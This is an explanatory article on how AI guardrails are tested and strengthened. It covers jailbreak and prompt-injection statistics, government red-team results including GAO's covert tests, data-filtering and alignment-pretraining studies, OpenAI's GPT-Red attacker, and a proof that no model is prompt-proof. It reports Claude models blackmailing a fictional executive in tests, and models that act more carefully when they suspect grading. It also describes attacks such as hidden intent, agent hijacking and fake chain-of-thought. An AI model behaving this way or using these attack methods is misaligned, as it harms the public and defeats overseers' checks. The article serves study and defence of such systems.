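OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains how the company collects these signs. A model trained for the task writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier moments that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. ChatGPT can then respond more cautiously to a request that would look harmless in a new conversation.

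OpenAI reported the following improvements from its updates. The second row is for GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model in ChatGPT.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations | 39% | 52% |

These figures are improvements in how often the model gave the intended safe response, but OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. If the 50% is a relative improvement, it could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, and a model at 90% would be far safer than one at 30%. Like OpenAI's other tests, these use difficult cases, so they can't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

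The summaries can also contain mistakes. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries, so the mistakes seem to do most people little harm. They could do more harm to a novelist who has spent weeks on a story about suicide. If a summary recorded the narrator's despair as the writer's own, ChatGPT might treat her next harmless question as a warning sign.

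## How are guardrails tested, and what do the tests find?

Developers often report that a new model is safer than the last, while outside testers often report getting past its safeguards within hours. Both can be right because they may have tested different things. Test results depend on whether the testers attacked the model alone or the whole product, whether they could change their approach after a refusal, how many attempts they had, and who judged whether a reply was harmful.

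### The model alone or the whole product

OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests and main safety tests of GPT-6 Astra without the classifiers and other safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT. As OpenAI points out, the results therefore cover only one layer of protection. They don't measure how likely a user is to get harmful help from ChatGPT.

The chance that a harmful request gets past the complete product is hard to work out from the model's score alone. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests. A filter might stop most of those requests, or very few if the disguises that worked on Astra also worked on the filter. Testers have to attack the complete product to find out.

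Test results for a complete product can go out of date quickly, because a developer can change a filter or a system prompt overnight without changing the model's name. Two users may also face different safeguards on the same day, since some companies are stricter with accounts they consider risky.

### Fixed prompts and attackers that adapt

The simplest test is a fixed list of harmful prompts, which is easy to repeat and the same for every model. OpenAI's fixed sets for Astra cover biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacker models wrote the prompts. One of these models was GPT-Red, which OpenAI uses to red-team its own models automatically.

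OpenAI also uses attacker models to produce training data, so a model might score well only because it has learned to recognise one attacker's habits. To check for this, OpenAI took half the prompts in each set from an attacker model it had not used in training. If Astra had refused the familiar attacker's prompts but complied with the other's, that would have shown that its training did not carry over to new attacks. A person might still think of an attack that neither model would.

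A fixed set of prompts can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI had told its attackers to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so it expected those models to do badly on the resulting prompts, and they did. Nobody had written the prompts to defeat Astra. For a fair comparison, an attacker would have to put the same effort into jailbreaking each model.

OpenAI therefore also used attackers that adapt, changing their strategy over several turns in response to the model's answers, as a determined person would. OpenAI developed them from its internal red-teaming exercises and kept them out of training too. It says they were quite different from the attackers that produced the training data, which makes Astra's improvement on this test better evidence that its training works on unfamiliar attacks.

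Adaptive tests are harder to repeat exactly, because each conversation depends on the model's replies. Their results also depend on the attacker's skill. A good score against a weak attacker is little evidence that a model will resist a stronger one, and attackers will probably be stronger next year.

### Illustration: 200 attempts at 0.5% each

A person who wants harmful help can try again after a refusal. The formula used earlier for long conversations also applies to repeated attacks. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

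1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a model fails only once in 200 attempts on average, so p is 0.5%. Over 200 attempts the result is:

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%

A developer could accurately report that this model resists 99.5% of attacks, and an outside tester could accurately report getting through in an afternoon.

For its adaptive tests, OpenAI reports a worst-case score, in which the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts. The model in the example would pass 99.5% of the time with one attempt, but only 37% of the time with 200. To pass 95% of the time with 200 attempts, it could give unsafe help in no more than about one attempt in 3,900.

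Such low failure rates are difficult to confirm. If a model withstands 1,000 independent attacks, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed is about 45%. A model would have to withstand almost 12,000 independent attacks before testers could be reasonably confident that its failure rate was below one in 3,900.

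Treating attempts as independent is an approximation, and it can be badly wrong. The table compares two models that both fail on 0.5% of first attempts. The first fails at that rate on every request. The second fails on 10% of attempts for one request in 20 and never fails on the others.

| Attempts at one request | Same weakness everywhere | Weakness on one request in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
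| 10 | 4.9% | 3.3% |
| 50 | 22% | 5.0% |
| 200 | 63% | 5.0% |

Persistence is very effective against the first model. Against the second, it stops helping after about 50 attempts, because success depends on whether the attacker has chosen a request for which the guardrails are weak.

A real attacker who learns which wording triggers a refusal can avoid it next time, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed than early ones. But the developer can respond by suspending the account or fixing the weakness, which may end the attack long before the 200th attempt.

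Gray Swan, a company that makes automated red-teaming tools, tested Astra against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while doing a task. The Astra system card reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every scenario were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, each attempt would have about a 0.6% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 69%. If the successes all came from a few weak scenarios, the chance might stay close to 8.5% however long the attacker continued.

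Gray Swan also estimated the rates for 1 and 10 attempts. These estimates help distinguish the two cases, since a rate that levels off after a few attempts suggests the weaknesses are concentrated in a few scenarios.

### Who decides what counts as harmful?

On its fixed test sets, OpenAI counted how often the model refused to provide unsafe assistance. In the adaptive tests, it scored replies by whether they could meaningfully help someone carry out the harmful request. The second method is a better measure of risk, because a model can agree to help and then write something useless.

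It is also harder to apply, because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of replies, so developers use other models as graders. As with filters, even a small error rate matters when harmful replies are rare. Suppose a grader checks 10,000 replies, of which 50 are harmful. If it catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag about 145 replies, of which only 45 are harmful. The reported rate of harmful replies would be almost three times the true rate.

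A grader that is too lenient misses harmful answers. A language model might judge instructions harmless when they are exactly what a chemist needed. Experts are more likely to catch such mistakes, but they are expensive and can check only a small sample. They may also be unable to test dangerous instructions by following them.

A model's awareness that it is being tested may also distort the results. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about how its work will be graded, rewarded or monitored. If a model behaves more carefully when it suspects a test, its score will overstate how carefully it behaves otherwise. OpenAI lists this awareness among the limitations of its tests of whether Astra respects restrictions, and it warns that a test without failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. The same problem could affect jailbreak tests.

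### Company teams, bounties and rivals

A developer's own red team can attack a model before release with full knowledge of how it works, and the company can fix whatever the team finds. OpenAI repeats jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on each new model to make sure they no longer work. Before launching Astra, OpenAI also ran new rounds of testing with its latest automated attackers. For the previous generation, it used universal jailbreaks found through intensive automated red-teaming to improve the filters around the model.

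A company that tests its own model has a product to sell, and it chooses what to test and what to publish. Outside testers have less to gain from a good result, but they usually know less about the system.

Bug bounties pay outsiders to report weaknesses and permit them to do what usage policies otherwise forbid. Anthropic first tested its classifiers this way. A bounty attracts people with very different ideas, but if it finds no weaknesses, that may only be because the reward was too small or the best attackers stayed away. For example, bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version of Anthropic's classifiers, but outside experts did.

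In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models, as described in The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with requests about terrorist attacks, biological weapons and drugs with little resistance. It judged OpenAI's reasoning model o3 better aligned than its own models. OpenAI found Claude more vulnerable to certain jailbreaks than OpenAI's models.

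Anthropic's favourable result for OpenAI's o3 is more convincing than a company's praise for its own model, because a company has a commercial interest in finding faults with a competitor. Both companies called the tests artificial. Anthropic also said that its setup might have disadvantaged OpenAI's models, particularly in tasks involving external tools.

### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced models, partly through voluntary agreements with developers. These agreements can give government experts early access and technical information that ordinary users don't have.

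AISI's experts attacked the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, and found a universal jailbreak. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, and it also worked when the model acted as an agent over several turns. Digital Today reports that finding it took about six hours of red-teaming.

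Six hours is very little compared with the thousands that people spent on Anthropic's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. But this doesn't show that one company's safeguards are hundreds of times stronger. Anthropic's early prototype was too strict for commercial use. Its classifiers also cover weapons, while OpenAI's cyber safeguards have to allow a lot of legitimate security work that resembles an attack. And AISI's specialists probably get more done in an hour than the average bounty hunter.

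The time it takes to find a jailbreak is still a useful measure, because it indicates who could spend long enough to find one. It is a weaker guide to how many people could use the jailbreak afterwards, because if the finder publishes it, the next user might need only a few minutes.

OpenAI updated its safeguards after AISI's test, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked. Such checks matter because Mindgard found that small changes got round OpenAI's fix for the disturbing images.

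OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a user's behalf. The team found two previously unknown security flaws. At first it thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but it then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the complete attack succeeded about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

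The test covered unauthorised action rather than harmful output, but the result is relevant to any system with several safeguards. A team that examined only the software or only the model might have concluded that the part it examined was safe enough.

### A wide range among models

Private companies also test models they didn't build. Cisco tested 15 models in May 2026 and reported attack success rates from 8% to 88%. Cisco sells security products and benefits when customers worry about the safety of the models they use, which is a reason to look closely at its methods, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

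With a range this wide, an average would describe hardly any of the models. A business choosing between them would need the result for each model it was considering, tested with the filters the business planned to use. Even against the model with the best result, repeated attempts could succeed. If each attempt had an 8% chance of success, and attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 would succeed is about 81%.

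### GAO's covert tests

Most of these tests involve some cooperation from the developer, or at least a laboratory setting. In spring 2026, GAO investigators instead tested ordinary commercial chatbots without telling the companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814) describes the results. GAO completed the report on October 16, 2026, and released it publicly on November 18.

Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire had asked how people could misuse commercial AI tools to threaten national security or the economy. GAO tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which it picked as the four most widely used US platforms based on survey and web traffic data, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). Investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about a mass-casualty attack with an explosive and two to a scenario about economic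 harm from an attack on the electrical grid.

Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) gives the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. GAO doesn't say which platform produced which result. It withholds its prompts but lists the general types of jailbreak the investigators used.

Both platforms in the explosives scenario refused at first, and one of the two in the grid scenario refused to give certain details, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. Both platforms in the grid scenario also removed some information after providing it. But the investigators eventually got usable information from all four platforms, in less than 12 hours of testing on each. GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

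Some of these reactions came too late to help. One company suspended an investigator's account after the testing had ended, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Two others removed parts of the chat histories after the investigators had seen the answers, and the auditors couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure or an error.

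GAO checked the information through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and called the resulting plans "largely viable". The chatbots made mistakes, including inaccurate maps and the wrong date for an event. For safety reasons, the investigators changed some of the checks and did not test every instruction. GAO assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, but did not estimate whether an attack would succeed.

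According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Kevin Walsh of GAO said in an interview that the test results are evidence that "these products are not fully in the control of the companies" that run them. Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, plans an early hearing on the risks.

### Too few trials

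Anthropic objected that GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance, that the tests captured only one point in time, and that they couldn't support a comparison between platforms. GAO agreed on all three points. It tested each platform with only one scenario, so a difference between two platforms could be due to the scenario's subject, the investigators' approach or luck.

Four successes out of four also leave the usual success rate very uncertain. If a team like GAO's had only an even chance against each platform, it would still succeed against all four about one time in 16. But one verified success on each platform is enough to support the narrower claim that determined users can get past the safeguards.

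In its letter to GAO, Anthropic accepted the narrower claim that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). Anthropic also said it couldn't verify GAO's findings and asked for enough detail to reproduce them and improve its safeguards. GAO withheld its prompts from the public, which makes its tests harder for attackers to copy but also prevents independent researchers from checking the results.

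### Older models and different accounts

All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. Google pointed out that GAO had used earlier models, and SpaceXAI said it had improved every layer of Grok's technology. GAO's tests can't show whether these improvements are real.

OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 ChatGPT responses on GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK reports that Astra generally refused more often and gave safer alternatives. OpenAI also said that Astra refused the requests behind three earlier responses that the company considered policy violations.

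The company did this assessment itself, using fixed prompts. GAO's investigators had chosen many of their prompts in response to the older model's output. If Astra had refused one, an investigator would have tried something else. The replay therefore shows that Astra handles those particular requests better, but it doesn't show that the same team would have failed to get past Astra's guardrails in 12 hours.

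SpaceXAI said that it applies different moderation policies to different users, and that GAO's paid US accounts had a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. Grok might therefore have been stricter with those other accounts. But a malicious user in the United States could also pay for a subscription.

### Harmless answers and a harmful whole

OpenAI also complained that GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from outside research and the investigators' own analysis. The distinction matters because the investigators had assembled the plans from the platforms' replies, other sources and their own experience. A chatbot that supplied one minor fact would be much less worrying than one that supplied the whole plan. GAO pointed OpenAI to more information in its description of its methods, and said that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use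 in an attack.

OpenAI and GAO may disagree partly because they were judging different things. OpenAI looked for individual replies that broke its rules. If the three it considered violations were among the 325 it reviewed, they made up less than 1% of ChatGPT's replies. GAO judged the combined effect of the replies. A model could do very well on the first measure and badly on the second, since a few bad replies, or many acceptable ones together, may be enough for an attacker.

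Walsh also described a company that reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and told the agency that about a third had received benign answers, a third refusals and a third redirections to something less harmful. That breakdown leaves little room for harmful answers, yet GAO got what it wanted. Either the harmful answers were too few to change these rough proportions, or some of the useful information was in answers that looked benign on their own. In the second case, a classifier that checked each exchange separately would have found little to flag.

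Walsh accepted that the refusals showed the safeguards working much of the time. He said the failures occurred because the technology cannot currently identify the motive behind a question. OpenAI's own policy depends on identifying motive. The company told GAO that its models should refuse when the context indicates illicit intent, even if the same information would be fine in another context. An investigator who hides the intent therefore removes the main reason to refuse.

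### Compared with a web search

Anthropic's most substantial objection was that GAO had no baseline. Without knowing what the same investigators could have found by ordinary means, nobody can say how much the chatbots helped them, which safety researchers call "uplift". GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work.

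However, in its summary for general readers, GAO says that the information wasn't new but that the platforms turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". The hours come from GAO's tests, but GAO had no control group to show whether the same work would take weeks or months without a chatbot. The claim may still be true, since chatbots are good at gathering and organising scattered information.

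To measure how much a chatbot helps an attacker, researchers could randomly assign people with similar skills to use either a search engine alone or a search engine and a chatbot. Both groups would get the same task and time limit, and experts would grade the results without knowing which group had produced them. If the two groups did equally well, the failure of the chatbot's safeguards would have given an attacker little advantage. The same failure would be far more serious if the chatbot group did much better or finished much sooner.

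## Can a model be made harder to persuade?

If a chatbot has never learned a dangerous fact, an attacker gains little by persuading it to help. Developers can therefore change the pretraining text as well as the training that follows. These remedies also help test the rival explanations of why persuasion works. If it works because of something in human writing, changing that writing in the pretraining text should make models harder to persuade. If it works because safety training is too narrow, broadening that training should help even when the pretraining text stays the same.

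### Removing dangerous knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to stop models from learning facts related to biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They left one model's data unfiltered. For the others, a program searched each document for listed terms, such as "pathogen", and flagged those with two or more matches, which were less than 10% of the total. The strictest version left out every flagged document. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

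The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed topics. When they couldn't compare the possible answers, they did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

They then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of this training, over ten times as many as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. This resistance is particularly useful for open-weight models. An attacker could train for longer, but would need good material. The public set of documents and questions that the team used cost over $200,000 to make.

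The filtered models still did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a model that can search the web could look up the information that filtering removed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company that keeps its model on its own servers could make use of this by connecting the model to a database of sensitive material for trusted users only.

Anthropic's effect was smaller. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to find and remove documents with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a model whose size Anthropic describes only as "medium", accuracy on multiple-choice questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

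(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

Tests of harmless abilities showed no significant drop. But even the unfiltered model did only slightly better than guessing, so the experiment gives little indication of how much filtering would remove from a leading model.

Anthropic also found that a filter can perform better in testing than in use. One classifier did best at sorting sample documents that models had written. When the team added it as a second check, the trained model had slightly more harmful knowledge than with no filtering. The researchers suspect that real web documents were too different from the samples.

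Some evidence suggests that filtering works better on larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, this made learning about medicine, the test subject, take about 7,000 times as much computing. Anthropic has also done newer research on dangerous knowledge with another company, according to AE Studio's *CBRN risk mitigation with Anthropic*.

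### Knowledge and willingness

A model without dangerous knowledge can still be easy to persuade. It may agree to help and then write instructions that don't work.

Removing toxic and other harmful text from pretraining data seems to be a poor way to change a model's willingness to produce harmful output. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies that tried this. After safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered data.

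O'Brien and colleagues speculate that a filter can remove a precise scientific fact because only a few documents contain it. They suggest that a tendency, such as trying to comply with harmful requests, doesn't depend on precise facts, and that a model may need to have seen bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. If giving in to persuasion is a tendency of this kind, it would be hard to filter out, because people defer to experts and return favours in almost every kind of writing.

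### Changing what a model reads about AI

Pretraining text also includes a lot of writing about AI, from films with murderous computers to research papers on deceptive models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this writing affects how a model behaves when it plays an AI assistant. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most of the writing about AI removed. For the other two, they added model-written documents about AI systems, which behaved badly in one set and well in the other. The added documents made up about 1% of the training text.

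The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before post-training. The added documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions, but not like those in the second.

| Pretraining text | First set | Second set |
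|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker, because 45% and 51% are both close to the 50% rate of harmful choices expected from guessing, and because the bad examples had no effect on the second set.

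Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training. When told in a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained with bad examples also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, which fits the idea that a model can learn what to avoid from bad examples.

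Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the good examples only in the last tenth of pretraining, so a developer could use the method without restarting pretraining. The method lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. The score on one test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 66% to 55% when the researchers included the examples throughout training. The method also did not prevent emergent misalignment after narrow training on bad examples.

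### Stories about well-behaved AI

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried a similar approach in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), after Claude models blackmailed a fictional executive in Anthropic's tests. They suspected that the models treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in science fiction would. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

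The team trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AI characters, all written by models. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Many of them described ordinary difficult conversations and explained what the AI character was thinking.

The result fits the idea that models pick up bad behaviour from fiction, but the team didn't remove any science fiction, and good examples might outweigh a bad tendency wherever it came from. Kutasov and colleagues also blame a gap in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, while the blackmail test gave the model control of an email account. They think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. If so, human writing and the gap in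 safety training are both part of the cause.

Tice and colleagues also tried public-domain novels rewritten to include a good AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These worked far less well than documents about situations like those in the test. The researchers suggest that novels spend too many words on plot and scenery, or that the small models they used couldn't apply the lesson to a very different setting. Anthropic used more capable models and combined its stories with other documents. Its team isn't sure which features of the stories matter.

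These experiments tested models on staged dilemmas in which no user flattered the model or claimed to be an expert. None of them removed fiction or everyday social writing from pretraining and then measured how easily the model could be persuaded.

Researchers could test this directly by pretraining one model without novels and conversations, and another without an equal amount of randomly chosen text. They could then post-train both models identically and test them with the same persuasive prompts and matched controls. The result might still be hard to interpret. A model trained on very few conversations might resist flattery only because it didn't recognise it, and it would probably be a poor chatbot. Its training data would also include many examples of people giving in to persuasion in letters, speeches and news reports.

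### Training against an automated attacker

Developers can also train the model on a wider range of attacks without changing the pretraining text. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how the company trains its automated attacker against a varied group of defender models.

1. GPT-Red receives a scenario that specifies what it can control, such as a web page or an email, and what counts as a successful attack. For example, it might have to make the defender send private data to an outside server.
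2. It writes an attack, observes the defender's response and tries again.
3. Training rewards GPT-Red for a successful attack. It rewards the defender for resisting the attack and also completing its original task, so refusing everything doesn't pay.
4. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards, and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

OpenAI doesn't sell the models that act as defenders in this process. After GPT-Red finished training, OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had helped train each main model since GPT-5.3, so the attacker and OpenAI's products improve in turn. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal because it is so good at attacks. In a test against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

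This training mainly targeted prompt injection, both the indirect kind described earlier and direct attempts by a user to override higher-authority instructions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, with no loss of normal abilities. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in OpenAI's own tests, up from 96.23%.

In the cyber jailbreak tests mentioned earlier, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%, so Astra failed to refuse about a fifth as often as Sol. OpenAI, which published these figures in September 2026, credits new training techniques.

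Half the prompts in Astra's fixed jailbreak sets came from a held-out attacker, so Astra couldn't do well on them just by recognising an attacker it knew from training. OpenAI doesn't say whether the 91.5% comes from those sets, so that figure is limited evidence that Astra can resist unfamiliar attacks. Astra's improvement against the adaptive held-out attackers is better evidence.

One would expect these gains if thin safety training were a large part of the problem. However, OpenAI also changed the mix of Astra's pretraining data to improve the model's alignment, and it doesn't describe the changes. Comparing Astra with Sol therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from attack training and how much from the changed pretraining data. The published scores also don't show whether Astra became harder to sway with flattery or mainly better at recognising technical tricks.

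Persuasion is harder to train against than data theft, because a program can check whether a model sent a file to the wrong server but not whether a user who claims to be a nurse is one. A model trained to ignore all such claims would resist false ones but be less useful to real nurses.

### What reasoning adds

OpenAI says reasoning before answering helps its models follow safety policies and resist attempts to get round them. A reasoning model can recall a relevant rule or notice a tactic such as flattery before it replies. But in the 2026 persuasion study, the tactics still worked on three models that reasoned first.

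Reasoning also gives attackers something new to imitate. An early version of GPT-Red discovered what OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, which present the attacker's text as the model's own reasoning. Reasoning alone didn't protect GPT-5.1, on which the attacks' success rate reached 95% or more. Further training against such attacks reduced the rate to below 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol but didn't eliminate the weakness.

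Models can also learn from explanations in their training examples. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an assistant resisting temptations much like those in the tests. This reduced the rate of harmful choices only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's answers in the training examples also discussed its values and the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%.

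In another set of examples, the assistant advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma. This set worked as well as one 28 times its size that closely resembled the tests. The explanations were in the visible replies, and the team had turned extended reasoning off.

A model that has learned why a rule exists may be better at rejecting a bad argument for breaking it. But these tests didn't include a user who argued back, and a model that responds well to good reasons might also be persuaded by clever bad ones.

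### The argument that no model is prompt-proof

All of these methods make harmful behaviour less likely. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that this can never be enough to protect a model against every prompt. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

P is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text. P₋ is the probability under a badly behaved component, and P₊ is the probability under a well-behaved one. The weight α is the badly behaved component's share before any prompt, and safety training makes it small.

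Their main result assumes that the share α is above zero, that the badly behaved component behaves badly on average, and that the two components stay distinguishable. The last assumption means that each further sentence typical of the badly behaved component adds, on average, more than a fixed amount of evidence, β, that the text comes from that component.

The argument then works like the earlier example of Bayes' rule with an obliging character. After n such sentences, the average log odds in favour of the bad component are at least:

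log( α / (1 − α) ) + n · β

The first term is a large negative number when α is tiny, but it stays fixed while the second grows with every sentence. A long enough prompt therefore makes the bad component dominate, however small its initial share.

The table shows how many sentences it takes, by this formula, for the bad component to become the more likely one. The values are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

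| Starting share of the bad component | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 7 | 70 |
| One in a million | 14 | 139 |
| One in a billion | 21 | 208 |

Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only seven sentences to the prompt needed to bring it out when β is 1. Making the two components harder to tell apart helps much more, but Wolf and colleagues found preliminary signs that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes bad behaviour more distinct, which would make it easier to bring out with a prompt.

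They extend the result to several common defences. A protective system prompt only forces the attacker to use a longer prompt. Limiting the length of each message doesn't help, because a user can spread the text over a conversation. These two results also assume a limit on how much the evidence can vary from sentence to sentence. Generating several replies and choosing the best also fails, since every candidate may be bad by then. The team used the method from its proof to make real models from Meta's LLaMA family misbehave.

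The assumption that α is above zero is hard to avoid, because a language model gives almost any text some small probability. The assumption that a real model behaves like a fixed mixture is less certain. Anthropic's researchers doubt a strict version of that view, as described earlier, and the study of the assistant axis found that a model's position on that axis depends mostly on the latest message. If old evidence fades, a longer prompt may not keep pushing the model in the same direction. The argument is also about behaviour in general, and a model could become fully willing to help with a weapon but still lack the knowledge to do it.

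The argument doesn't apply to outside filters because it covers only what the model writes. A system that chooses the best of several replies still has to return one of them, but a filter can block them all. A filter can also examine the prompt, and a long passage of badly behaved text should be fairly easy to detect. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a product that is safe against every prompt, but adding filters doesn't guarantee one, because filters make mistakes too.

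The argument also doesn't rule out limits on use. It guarantees that a harmful prompt exists, but that prompt may be longer than the service allows. If an attacker needed 208 sentences, a limit of 50 for the whole conversation would stop that attack. Starting a new conversation wouldn't get round the limit, because the model would no longer have the earlier text, but it would give the attacker another chance to find a shorter prompt that works. The service would therefore also need to limit attempts, for instance by suspending accounts after repeated violations.
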